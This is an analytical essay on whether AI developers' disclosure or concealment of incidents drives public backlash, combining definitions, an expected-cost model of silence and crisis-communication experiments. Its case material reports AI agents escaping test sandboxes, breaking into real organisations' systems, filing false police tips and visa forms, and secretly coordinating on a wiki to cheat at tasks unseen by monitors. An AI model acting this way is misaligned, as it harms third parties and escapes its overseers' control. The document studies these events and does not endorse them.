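# How concealing or disclosing a single AI incident shapes public backlash

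## What counts as an incident, a disclosure, a concealment and a backlash

A company that builds AI systems often learns of a failure before anyone else does, because its staff hold the logs and the people affected may not know that an AI system was involved. The company then has to decide whether to disclose the failure, and if so to whom, when and in what words. Regulators can leave that choice to the company or make part of the disclosure compulsory. Carmakers and nuclear operators faced the same problem long before AI developers did. Many people believe that a cover-up does more damage than the failure. Whether that is true of AI depends partly on what counts as a cover-up and as damage.

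A small case from 2026 illustrates most of the difficulties in defining these terms. On 18 July an AI model filled in a tip form on a Philadelphia police website, falsely suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic, the US company that makes the model (Claude Haiku 4.5), had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, including the one with the form. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records, and the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them in October, according to the Associated Press story in Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic could probably have kept quiet. Instead it made a self-disclosure, meaning that the responsible organisation revealed its own failure before anyone else could. Researchers call this "stealing thunder". The police department called the delay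 "unacceptable".

### Incidents and near misses

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside the limits people have set for it. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. These are working definitions, as the field has no agreed ones. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a summary of their policy memo to New York State, Matias and Zhang (2026) point out that no standards exist for AI incidents and argue that transparency efforts will stay unreliable until someone develops them.

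The closest thing to an official American definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, an October 2026 document by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It covers AI agents, systems that can take actions by themselves in pursuit of a goal, and uses "super intelligence" where most people write AI. It defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures by which the operator defines the task or maintains human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. A control near miss is an occurrence that stopped short of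 this but carried "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of it.

The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. NIST had outlined a similar division in slides from May 2026, between AI as the object of an attack and AI as the subject doing the harm. One event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident, as when an agent breaks into a stranger's server without instructions to do so.

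*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) illustrates the definition with another of Anthropic's disclosures. Anthropic had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it. In May and August, it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. The model had not been hacked, nor had it hacked the department. If a monitor had stopped the model after it opened the live form but before it submitted anything, the episode would have been a near miss.

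The definition still leaves a good deal to the company applying it. "Significant" has no threshold, and the agencies list severity scores among the work they have yet to do. The Philadelphia tip is a hard case for another reason: Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data or make purchases, but by its own account "the instructions did not rule out form submissions." Whether the model broke a limit therefore turns on whether a ban on lying to the police was implicit in the task. (The agencies do count implicit policies.)

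Many harmful events also fall outside the federal definition. A diagnostic system that misses tumours and a chatbot that gives a user bad medical advice don't compromise any control, but both are AI incidents in the wider sense because they cause harm. The agencies treat an agent that an attacker has hijacked with planted instructions mainly as a security matter, though Hoefer observes that a hijacking and an uninstructed action can produce similar headlines. The wider sense is more useful for studying backlash, since there is little reason to expect an angry public to sort events the way a standards body does.

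### Four things people call a cover-up

Matias and Zhang write that after the first disclosures of summer 2026, developers identified similar incidents that "had not been previously discovered or disclosed". Failing to discover an incident is very different from failing to disclose it, but people tend to call both a "cover-up". It helps to separate four situations: the developer doesn't know about the incident, knows but stays silent, discloses only part of it, or gives a false account.

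A company cannot conceal an incident it does not know about, so its silence in that case is a failure of detection. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search missed a batch of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. The batch contained a fourth break-in, from January, which Anthropic had not known about for about seven months and so could not have concealed. The company may still have been at fault, because a company decides how hard to look, and Anthropic's next search covered some 481 million transcripts. Matias and Zhang note that the makers of open-weight models, which anyone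 can download and run, can see little of what those models go on to do.

Staying silent means knowing about the failure and withholding it. During a security test in May 2026, Google's Gemini model got into the websites of three real companies. Google said nothing publicly until the *Wall Street Journal* approached it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026), which relays reporting by The Verge. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reported that, according to a Google vice president, the company had made sure the three businesses knew, so Google withheld the news from the public but not from those businesses.

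Google explained its silence by saying that it did not regard the episode as misalignment, which is roughly a model pursuing something its makers did not intend. It called the episode "mistaken identity" because the testers had made up a company whose name happened to match a real internet domain, and the model took real sites for part of the exercise. In Google's defense, the model was arguably following instructions. But the federal definition, which appeared a month later, does not depend on the model's motives, and the agencies' own examples include an agent exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error. Either way, a company can stay silent by deciding, in good faith or bad, that an event is not the kind that gets reported, and we know about Google's silence only because it ended.

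A partial disclosure can be declared or undeclared. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the report that included the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic said that it had left out the names of the organisations and some of the detail. It explained that naming them would expose weaknesses in their systems and that they had asked not to be named. Readers of that report know what is missing and can press Anthropic about it. A disclosure would be partial and undeclared if a developer announced that its agent "reached an external server" but left out that the agent copied patient records from it. That announcement would deceive readers even though every word was true.

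A disclosure can be false. For example, the robotaxi company Cruise admitted to US prosecutors in 2024 that it had filed a false report about a crash in 2023.

A company conceals an incident when it stays silent, gives a partial account or gives a false one. The mildest form is a partial account that the company says is partial. A company that does not know about an incident is not concealing it. This distinction matters because observers can judge the two cases differently. They may attribute a missed incident to a lack of skill or care and see it as a competence failure, whereas a false report looks like dishonesty or disregard for others, which is an integrity failure. The same event can lead to either judgement, depending on what the company knew and what it said.

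### From the event to the full account

The history of an incident has six moments, though some incidents never reach the later ones. The dates for the Philadelphia case come from the company's report and from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch and the BBC.

| Moment | Philadelphia tip, 2026 | Days after the event |
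|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 July | 0 |
| Detection by the company | 28 September | 72 |
| Notice to those affected | 7 October (police) or 8 October (Anthropic) | 81 or 82 |
| Report to a regulator or government | White House briefing, by 9 October | 83 at most |
| Public statement | 9 October | 83 |
| Full account | Open; Anthropic said its view "may change with further analysis" | – |

Detection lag is the time from the event to the moment the organisation learns of it, which was 72 days in this case. Disclosure lag is the time from learning of the event to telling a given audience, so an incident has a separate disclosure lag for each audience. Here it was nine or ten days for the police and eleven for the public. When the police department complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting", it combined the two kinds of lag, but nearly nine-tenths of its wait was detection lag.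 A rule requiring companies to report within a day of discovery would have shortened that wait by little more than a week, while better monitoring might have removed most of it. Hoefer similarly finds at least three different clocks in the episode.

The order of the moments can vary. NIST, NSA and CISA list coordinating with affected parties, then notifying government, then informing the public. An outsider can change that order at any point by noticing the failure, or by calling with questions, as the *Journal* did.

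The full account tends to come last because the cause of a failure takes time to find. AI systems are complicated enough that this can take weeks, according to the guidebook on AI incident response by In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works for the US intelligence agencies. Anthropic published its detailed assessment of the July break-ins 41 days after first announcing them, and by then the count had risen from three incidents to four. An early statement may therefore be incomplete without any intent to conceal, and an outsider reading it on the day can't be sure whether anything was deliberately left out.

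### Backlash at three levels

Backlash is a measurable turn against a company, an industry or a technology, whether in trust, use, sales, share price or law. Spillover occurs when blame or lost trust spreads from the organisation at fault to others that were not. A company can face little backlash while its industry faces more, which is one reason to distinguish backlash against a company from backlash against an industry or a technology.

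To measure backlash against a company, researchers can survey trust in it, count its users and sales, or track its share price. The share price reacts within hours and reflects the decisions of people risking their own money. But only listed companies have one. Anthropic was still filing the papers for a stock market listing in October 2026, so it had no public share price to show how investors reacted to its disclosures that summer. For a company like Google, a mishap in a model test is a tiny part of what investors consider when pricing the shares. Even where the measure works, it reflects expected profit, and a firm whose customers have no alternative may anger many people without losing any profit.

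The obvious measures of backlash across the industry are rivals' share prices, trust in "AI companies" as a group, and new rules that bind every developer. Averages across rivals can mislead, because some rivals lose trust by association while others gain customers who leave the company involved, and the two effects can cancel out.

Total use, bans or moratoria, and surveys about AI in general measure backlash against the technology. The problem with the surveys is that "AI" makes some respondents think of chatbots and others of driverless cars.

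Stated trust can also fall while use rises. In September 2026, during a run of disclosures about misbehaving agents, Meta released an agent system called Muse, which by Matias and Zhang's account quickly reached over four million users. That number shows that many people were willing to use an agent, but not whether they trusted it or had heard the news. People use software because their employer chose it, because it came with their phone, or because it is convenient enough to put up with. In a survey, people can state an opinion without giving anything up. Neither usage figures nor poll figures are enough on their own to show whether there was a backlash.

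Changes in law last longest, and their causes are the easiest to misread. At least some of the government's response in 2026 was under way before the summer's disclosures began. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) records that NIST gathered more than 400 people on 14 May to discuss how to manage AI incidents, in response to an earlier federal directive. The response can look like an effect of Anthropic's report, published on 9 October, because the White House's new task force on advanced AI declared that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and the three agencies issued their voluntary practices on 16 October.

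### Separating one incident from the rest

The effect of a single incident is also hard to pin down when announcements come close together, as they did in 2026, when four organisations made at least seven in eighty days. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which encouraged other laboratories to review their own records. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported an incident from its own trial of an Anthropic model, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, OpenAI published six reports of concerning behaviour, and Google confirmed a lapse in its security testing. *Google is the latest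 AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) described Google as having been one of the only AI labs without a disclosed lapse. The Philadelphia report followed on 9 October.

A simple comparison of opinion before and after one of these dates can't separate its effect from the effects of the others or from an existing trend. If trust in AI companies had been falling for a year, some of the drop after an announcement would have happened without it.

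The standard remedy is to compare the company at fault with similar companies that had no incident, but spillover from the incident to those companies makes the comparison unreliable. Suppose trust in the company at fault drops by six points and trust in its rivals drops by four. The comparison gives an effect of two points. That is correct if the other four points reflect a general decline in opinion. If the incident itself lowered trust in the rivals, the true effect on the company is six points, and the comparison has subtracted the spillover one would want to measure. Both cases produce the same figures. In 2026, the comparison was also harder because most of the natural comparison companies had incidents of their own.

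The public also learns about a failure and how it was disclosed at the same time. Many readers learned from a single news story that Google's model had entered three companies' websites and that Google had not said so for months. If their trust fell, no poll taken afterwards could measure how much of the fall was due to the break-in and how much was due to Google's silence.

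## How to weigh disclosure against silence

A company that has found a failure in its own AI system usually can't predict how the public will react, but it can work out what its choice depends on. If it discloses, it pays a cost D for certain: lost customers, a regulator's questions, perhaps a lower share price. If it stays silent and nobody finds out, it pays nothing. If somebody does find out, it pays C, which includes the anger at the failure as well as the anger at the concealment. Call the chance of discovery p. Silence then costs p × C on average, so it is cheaper for the company only when

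p < D/C

As a hypothetical example, suppose disclosure costs a company 10 (D) and silence costs it 40 if the incident is discovered (C), in any unit of money. The threshold is then 10/40, or 25%. If the company puts the chance of discovery at 10%, silence has an expected cost of 4, compared with 10 for disclosure. At 50%, the expected cost of silence is 20, so the company should disclose.

The popular belief that the cover-up is worse than the failure means that C is larger than D. In this example C is four times D, but a company that cares only about its own losses still does better by hiding any failure with less than a one-in-four chance of coming out. If the chance is 5%, C has to be more than twenty times D before hiding becomes a mistake. So even if the belief is correct, a company may have no selfish reason to disclose. The chance of getting caught matters as much as how much worse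 the cover-up is, on which experiments and product recalls offer some evidence.

That chance has to cover the whole period in which the failure could come out. A 5% chance each year adds up to about 40% over ten years. An executive who plans to leave in two years faces only about a 10% chance that the failure will come out before then, and may choose silence where the company's owners would not. Working with averages also assumes that the company can absorb the loss. A start-up that would go bankrupt if it lost 40 has reason to disclose even when p is well below 25%.

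### Losses to the rest of the industry

Suppose the failure also harms the AI industry through lost customers or harsher laws. The industry loses 20 if the company discloses and 200 if someone exposes a cover-up, and the company bears a tenth of these losses on top of its own. The company now loses 10 + 2 = 12 if it discloses and 40 + 20 = 60 if someone exposes a cover-up, so its threshold falls to 20%. The combined losses for everyone in the industry are 30 and 240, so their threshold is 12.5%.

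When p is between 12.5% and 20%, hiding the incident helps the company but hurts the industry. At 15%, for example, the company loses 9 on average if it stays silent and 12 if it discloses, while its rivals lose 27 if it stays silent and 18 if it discloses.

This seems to support making companies disclose only if an honest disclosure does the industry little harm. Suppose instead that news of the failure frightens people about AI however they hear it, and the industry loses 100 after a disclosure. The company's threshold rises to 33% (20/60), and the threshold for everyone together rises further, to 46% (110/240). At a 40% chance of discovery, the company would disclose, although the industry would lose less on average if the company kept quiet (96 against 110).

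| Industry loss after disclosure | Industry loss after an exposed cover-up | Company's threshold | Threshold for everyone in the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 20 | 200 | 20% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 200 | 33% | 46% |

A selfish company hides more than its rivals would like when the industry loss after disclosure is below 50, and discloses more than they would like when it is above 50. At 50, the industry's loss from disclosure is a quarter of its loss from an exposed cover-up, the same ratio as in the company's own losses. Which case is more realistic depends on how readily people blame a whole technology for one failure.

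### Hiding more than one incident

A company with one failure to hide often has others. Suppose it is hiding ten incidents, each with an independent 10% chance of coming out. The chance that all ten stay hidden is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one comes out is about 65%.

That figure sounds damning, but it doesn't make hiding a mistake by itself. If each exposure leaves the other incidents hidden, the company can expect one exposure, at a cost of 40, whereas disclosing all ten would cost 100. The answer changes if one discovery leads people to the rest. Each incident then has a 65% chance of exposure, far above the 25% threshold, and hiding all ten costs 260 on average. Three linked incidents are already enough to tip the balance, because each then has a 27% chance of exposure. (Ten incidents exposed together might do less damage than ten separate scandals. Even so, hiding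 them costs more than disclosing them if the joint exposure costs above about 154.)

In 2026 one discovery tended to lead to another. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, the six reports OpenAI released in September reached back to the previous October. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, compared incidents to cockroaches, saying that somebody who finds two in the house should raise their estimate of how many there are by more than two.

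### How AI failures come out

The chance of discovery depends on who else has evidence of the failure, and sometimes the victim does. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company noticed the July intrusion, reconstructed it from a log of more than 17,000 events and called in outside specialists and the police. The company published this account on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing days after Hugging Face had shut it down, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. If OpenAI had then kept quiet, it would have risked being identified by an investigation already under way.

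Some victims do not notice an AI incident. Anthropic initially found three organisations that its models had broken into. It ‌was at first able to reach two of them, and neither had detected the activity. If Anthropic had stayed silent, those two would probably not have exposed the break-ins.

Outside evaluators are harder to keep quiet, at least when they work for a government. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking challenge 122 times and found that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. AISI announced this itself, and the two companies could only respond. Liu and Gold reported for CNN, in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*, that Anthropic pointed out the institute had tested the models under "deliberately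 permissive conditions".

A commercial tester has less reason to publish, since the developers are its customers. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the testing firm Irregular told developers in late July that their models had breached real systems during its tests. Anthropic says it was the one that told Irregular. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed separately over seven weeks, with Google last. Irregular confirmed that all four had the same problem only after Google had admitted its part. While Google stayed silent, Irregular knew about its incident, and each announcement by a rival gave journalists another reason to ask about Google.

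Employees can reveal what managers knew. In September, The Straits Times carried a New York Times investigation, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), based on e-mails in which two employees warned top executives months before the break-ins. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so the models could be released on time. Such a leak is especially damaging because it can turn an apparent competence failure into an integrity failure.

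But employees who talk take a risk. In the same week, OpenAI fired three researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, notes that it isn't clear whether the information was related to the incidents. She also quotes Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the research group LawAI, as saying that California law protects whistleblowers who go to the government, the police or their own company, but not those who go to the press or a private group. Firings like these may lower p even if the company had good grounds for them.

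A lawsuit can make private records public long after the event. Kentucky's attorney general has sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, and a newly unredacted version of the complaint contains conversations from 2025. The state alleges that the chatbots encouraged users, some of them children, to starve and harm themselves (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). These remain allegations, and harmful conversations don't prove that the company knew about them.

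Reviews of old records can also reveal failures. In July, Anthropic found evidence of break-ins that had been in its files for up to three months, and the search took a day. A company that keeps its logs therefore has to consider everyone who may read them later, including new managers, outside auditors and courts.

Unlike the products of older industries, AI agents can leave evidence of an incident across the public internet. In late August two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found more than 15,000 edits on a German programmers' wiki, where OpenAI's agents had been swapping tips on how to cheat at their tasks. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody had tipped the researchers off. According to Mowshowitz, they got some of their leads by asking OpenAI's own model Sol where it would look for message boards if it went rogue.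 OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI denied its lawyers had pressured anyone. As models get better at searching, outsiders will find such traces more easily, so an incident that a company can conceal today may still be discovered later.

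### How audiences interpret silence

Economists have argued that silence hurts a company even if nobody finds out what it is hiding, because audiences draw conclusions from the silence itself. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed that under certain conditions every company ends up disclosing. *Silence is Safest* (2018) explains the reasoning, which economists call unravelling. The company with the best news discloses it. The audience concludes that the silent companies have worse news, so the company with the second-best news gains by disclosing too, and so on.

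Suppose four developers have had zero, one, two and three incidents this year. If none of them publishes a count, customers who know the range assume an average of 1.5 for each. The developer with no incidents therefore publishes its count, which raises the average for the other three to 2. The developer with one incident now has a reason to publish, and doing so raises the average for the last two to 2.5. The developer with two then publishes as well, and the last one gains nothing from silence because everyone can work out that it has had three.

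This works only if companies cannot lie, disclosure is free, and the audience knows that each company has the information. AI developers don't meet these conditions very well. A developer can document an incident but can hardly prove that it had none, so the chain above may fail at its first step. Disclosure also takes staff time and may show attackers a system's weak points. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* treats costly disclosure as a separate explanation for silence, following Robert Verrecchia's 1983 work. *Silence is Safest* examines another obstacle, that a company may not know what its audience wants. If a developer reports that its model stopped attacking a target after identifying it as real, the report will reassure some readers and alarm others.

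The most important condition here is that the audience knows the company is informed. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) argues that managers hold back even information whose release wouldn't hurt the business because outsiders can't tell a company with something to hide from one that knows nothing. Jung and Kwon (1988) developed this explanation further.

An invented example shows how much this can conceal. Each developer's incident record has a severity score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and three in four developers know their own score. The audience knows these odds but not which developers are informed. In equilibrium, informed developers disclose scores below about 67 and hide higher ones. Half of the silent developers then don't know their scores, which average 50, and the other half are hiding scores that average 83. The audience can't tell the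 two groups apart, so it assumes a score of about 67 for every silent developer. Silence therefore helps a developer that knows its score is 80 but would hurt one that knows its score is 60. If 96% of developers knew their scores, they would hide only the worst sixth.

Managers seem to disclose milder cyberattacks and withhold more severe ones. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, found this pattern by comparing attacks that firms disclosed with attacks that firms withheld and outsiders later uncovered.

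The AI industry in July 2026 also fits the theory. KQED noted at the time that the lack of reports from Google DeepMind, Meta and others didn't necessarily mean that nothing had happened. Google's break-ins had happened two months earlier. Google may have been silent at first because it hadn't detected them, but after Irregular told it about them, its silence was concealment. Outsiders couldn't see that the reason for the silence had changed.

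Poor monitoring at some companies therefore makes it easier for others to hide what they know. Hiding it becomes harder when outsiders can tell which companies have looked. In a later model, Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, found that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has received information. Because Anthropic announced its review, it can no longer easily claim not to know what those test runs contain.

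*No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models companies that risk lawsuits for failing to disclose bad news. Investors can then take silence as a good sign, the reverse of the usual inference, and companies publish good news less often because they have less need to. But silence is reassuring only about failures that the law covers. California's frontier AI law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and according to KQED it excludes the kind of test that OpenAI was running in July.

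### The cover-ups nobody counts

History is a poor guide to p, the chance that a concealed incident is discovered, because successful cover-ups leave no record. Every cover-up in the newspaper archives failed, so an estimate based on famous cases would put p at 100%, however many cases it included.

Estimates of C, the loss from an exposed cover-up, may be too high as well. Amir and colleagues found that share values fell by about 3.6% in the month when outsiders uncovered an attack the company had withheld, and by 0.7% after an attack the company disclosed. At face value, this means disclosure has the smaller expected loss when p, the chance of exposure, is above 19%. But the withheld attacks were worse to begin with, so part of the larger fall was due to the attack itself. Outsiders are also more likely to uncover failures that hurt many people, which would make the losses from exposed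 cover-ups larger than those from the average cover-up if it were exposed. The bias could run the other way if companies guard their most damaging secrets best. The evidence that case studies overstate p is therefore much clearer than the evidence that they overstate C.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud stays hidden by studying the former clients of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed in 2002. These companies had to find new auditors, and regulators, investors and journalists examined them more closely than usual. They had three times as much detected fraud as other companies, according to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*. If Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, people normally detect about a third of frauds, or fewer if the closer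 examination also missed some.

A one-in-three chance of discovery would exceed the 25% threshold in the worked example and so favour disclosure. The one-in-three figure doesn't transfer easily to AI, because listed companies must open their accounts to outside auditors, while few outsiders ever see a developer's test logs. Anthropic's review in July resembled the Andersen episode on a small scale, and even that closer scrutiny missed a break-in. One review is far too little to calculate a detection rate, but it gives no reason to think the rate for AI incidents is high.

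### People outside the industry

The calculation so far counts only losses to AI companies and leaves out the people a warning would have protected, such as the users of a faulty medical chatbot or the owners of the next server that a model breaks into. Silence harms them whether or not anyone discovers the cover-up, so their losses don't depend on p. In the original example, suppose that hiding the failure causes outsiders an average loss of 5. Silence then leads to a smaller total loss than disclosure only if 5 + 40p is less than 10, which halves the threshold for p to 12.5%. If outsiders lose 10 or more on average, silence never leads to a smaller total loss, even if the cover-up is certain to stay hidden.

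Von Arx believes that the wiki incident was a case of this kind and doubts that the attack on Hugging Face would have happened if OpenAI had disclosed what its agents were doing. In Mowshowitz's timeline, visitors from OpenAI's internet addresses appeared on the wiki on 21 and 22 June and the attack began on 9 July, which would have left about two and a half weeks for a warning. Nobody can test the claim, though, because OpenAI has not said when it learned of the wiki activity, and the attack came out of a different exercise, in which the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw. A warning might have led OpenAI or others to check their remaining test environments, or it might have changed nothing.

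The formula also leaves out legal duties. A company could add a fine to C, and in the original example a fine of 60 for concealment would raise C to 100 and cut the threshold to 10%. But a company that conceals an incident it has a duty to report is breaking the law, however small the expected fine. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe within two, according to Nolan. These reports don't necessarily become public. The European Commission confirmed that it had received one from OpenAI about the wiki only after Reuters broke the story, and it would not say when the report had arrived.

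## What experiments show about telling the news first

The comparison between D and C rests on the assumption that people judge a failure more harshly when somebody else reveals it. Psychologists began testing that assumption in the early 1990s, first on mock juries and later on readers of news about companies. Researchers usually write two versions of a news story about a failure. In one, the company announces the failure itself, and in the other, a prosecutor, a watchdog or a newspaper exposes it. Each participant reads one version, picked at random, and rates how credible the company is, how much they trust it and sometimes whether they would buy from it.

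This method can separate anger at the failure from anger at how it became public, which a poll after a real incident cannot do. Both groups read about the same failure, and only chance decides who reads which version. If the groups' average ratings differ by more than chance would explain, who broke the news caused the difference.

In the first mock trials, jurors heard a damaging fact about the defendant from his own side, from the prosecution, or not at all. According to *Softening the Blow* (Fennis and Stroebe, 2013), jurors found the defendant more credible and were less likely to convict when his own side brought up the fact first. In 2005 Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen applied the idea to organisations in crisis. According to *The Impact of the Content and Timing of Organizational Crisis Communication* (Claeys, 2012), they found that an organisation seemed more credible if it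 broke its own bad news, and that the extra credibility made the crisis seem less severe.

### How much a company gains

Claeys and Verolien Cauberghe asked 137 Belgians to read about fraud at a fictional computer hardware maker. Either the company or the public prosecutor revealed the fraud, and in half of the versions the company also apologised. Without an apology, readers rated the company's credibility at 3.29 out of 7 when it revealed the fraud itself and 2.58 when the prosecutor did. With an apology, the company scored 3.41 in both cases, so apologising helped mainly when the prosecutor had exposed the fraud.

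This result is tentative. If an apology made the same difference in both situations, chance would still produce a pattern this strong about once in eighteen tries, and researchers usually want less than once in twenty. Nearly a quarter of the people who read the self-disclosure version also did not notice that the company had come forward, which probably shrank the measured advantage. All four scores were below the scale's midpoint of 4, so readers on average leaned towards disbelieving the company even when it had confessed.

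Fennis and Stroebe measured what people did as well as what they thought. They showed 65 Dutch students a news story about a cholesterol drug that caused headaches, then offered them a free health check on CD-ROM from the drug's fictional maker. When the company had announced the side effect itself, 20 of 34 students ordered the disc (59%). When an outside agency had announced it, 4 of 31 did (13%). The gap is large, but with so few students the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 26 to 66 percentage points. Ordering a free disc also requires much less trust than taking the company's drug.

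Fennis and Stroebe ran two further experiments, with 71 and 74 students, using the names of real companies. A paint and chemicals maker had spilled waste into the Rhine, and an insurer had rejected valid claims. Fennis and Stroebe told some students that the company had a good record and others that it had a bad one. The table shows the average ratings, where higher is better.

| Source | Company | Rating | Company reveals the failure | Someone else reveals it |
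|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claeys | Computer firm, no apology | Credibility, 1–7 | 3.29 | 2.58 |
| Claeys | Computer firm, apology | Credibility, 1–7 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| Fennis and Stroebe | Chemicals maker, bad record | Trustworthiness, 1–5 | 2.83 | 2.31 |
| Fennis and Stroebe | Chemicals maker, good record | Trustworthiness, 1–5 | 2.77 | 2.78 |
| Fennis and Stroebe | Insurer, bad record | Trustworthiness, 1–5 | 2.60 | 2.30 |
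| Fennis and Stroebe | Insurer, good record | Trustworthiness, 1–5 | 3.01 | 3.16 |

Only the companies with a bad record gained from coming forward. The small drop for the well-regarded insurer could be due to chance. A company with a good record seems to get the benefit of the doubt whoever breaks the news, so an AI developer that people already trust may gain less from disclosing than one they distrust. However, Fennis and Stroebe didn't measure trust before the bad news, so they can't tell whether coming forward prevented damage or won back trust the company had already lost.

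### Why coming forward might help

One explanation is that people expect companies to protect themselves, so a company that volunteers damaging news surprises them and seems honest. That would explain why companies with bad records gained most, since people would least expect them to confess. Claeys and Cauberghe also found that the timing of the news no longer predicted a company's reputation once they controlled for the company's credibility, which suggests that timing affects reputation through credibility. Fennis and Stroebe found much the same for trustworthiness. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because participants rated the company's credibility and reputation in the same sitting, and anyone who disliked the company would rate it lower on both.

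If people credit a confession because it surprises them, they should give it less credit when the truth was about to come out anyway. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2018 study in which Krylova and colleagues found that people judged confessors more credible when a third party was unlikely to have discovered the failure. Disclosure therefore earns the most credit when p is low, which is also when a selfish company has the least reason to disclose.

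Credit for candour may also depend on people not thinking carefully about the case. *How Processing Resources Shape the Influence of Stealing Thunder on Mock-Juror Verdicts* compared mock jurors who could think the case through with others who could consider it only superficially. The defendant's candour reduced guilty verdicts only in the second group, who seem to have used his credibility as a shortcut. A regulator who reads a developer's whole incident report may therefore give less credit for candour than someone who reads only the headline.

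Another explanation is that people lose interest in bad news they have already heard. Claeys tested this by tracking where people looked on a screen. In her first experiment, 66 students read a set of newspaper articles, which for some included a soap company's admission that its product had burned customers after the company cut back on safety checks. All the students later saw several articles, including one in which a consumer organisation attacked the company, and chose which one to read properly. Those who had seen the admission spent about 8 seconds on the body of the attack, and the others about 22. Among students who had not seen the admission, those who read the attack for longer thought worse of the company (a correlation of −0.62), but reading time and opinion were unrelated among those who had seen it.

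In her second experiment, with 86 students, the failure was this time a dangerous bacterium on vegetables. Students who read that it was infecting students in their own city behaved much as in the first experiment, spending 13 seconds reading the attack if the company had come forward and 25 seconds if it hadn't. Students who read that it was infecting elderly people in the Netherlands spent 17 seconds if the company had come forward and 13 if it hadn't. The company's admission therefore reduced attention to the attack only among people with a personal stake in the news. The claim that attention changes opinion also rests on correlations, and students who already disliked the company may have read the attack for longer.

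The company benefits when readers skip the attack, but those readers may miss a warning that the company left out of its own announcement.

Candour might also make the failure look smaller, because people wonder why a company would harm itself and decide that the news can't be so bad. The evidence conflicts. Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen found that self-disclosure made a crisis seem less severe, but Lee's *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found no effect on perceived severity. *How to tell the crisis* (2025), a West Virginia University study of companies that reported their own legal violations, found that self-disclosure changed how severe the crisis seemed, which affected people's anger and, in turn, their opinion of the company. However, the effect depended on the company's past record of social responsibility. The explanation based on surprise has better support, despite the weaknesses in its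 evidence.

### When the advantage disappears

It isn't clear whether the type of failure matters, because two Dutch experiments contradict each other. *An experimental study into the effects of self-disclosure and crisis type* (Hegner, Beldad and Hulzink, 2018), with 180 participants, compared harm from a faulty product with moral harm. Coming forward protected trust in the brand after moral harm but gave no advantage after product harm. *Should the shady steal thunder?* (2018), with 273 participants, found that coming forward worked better than being exposed after product harm.

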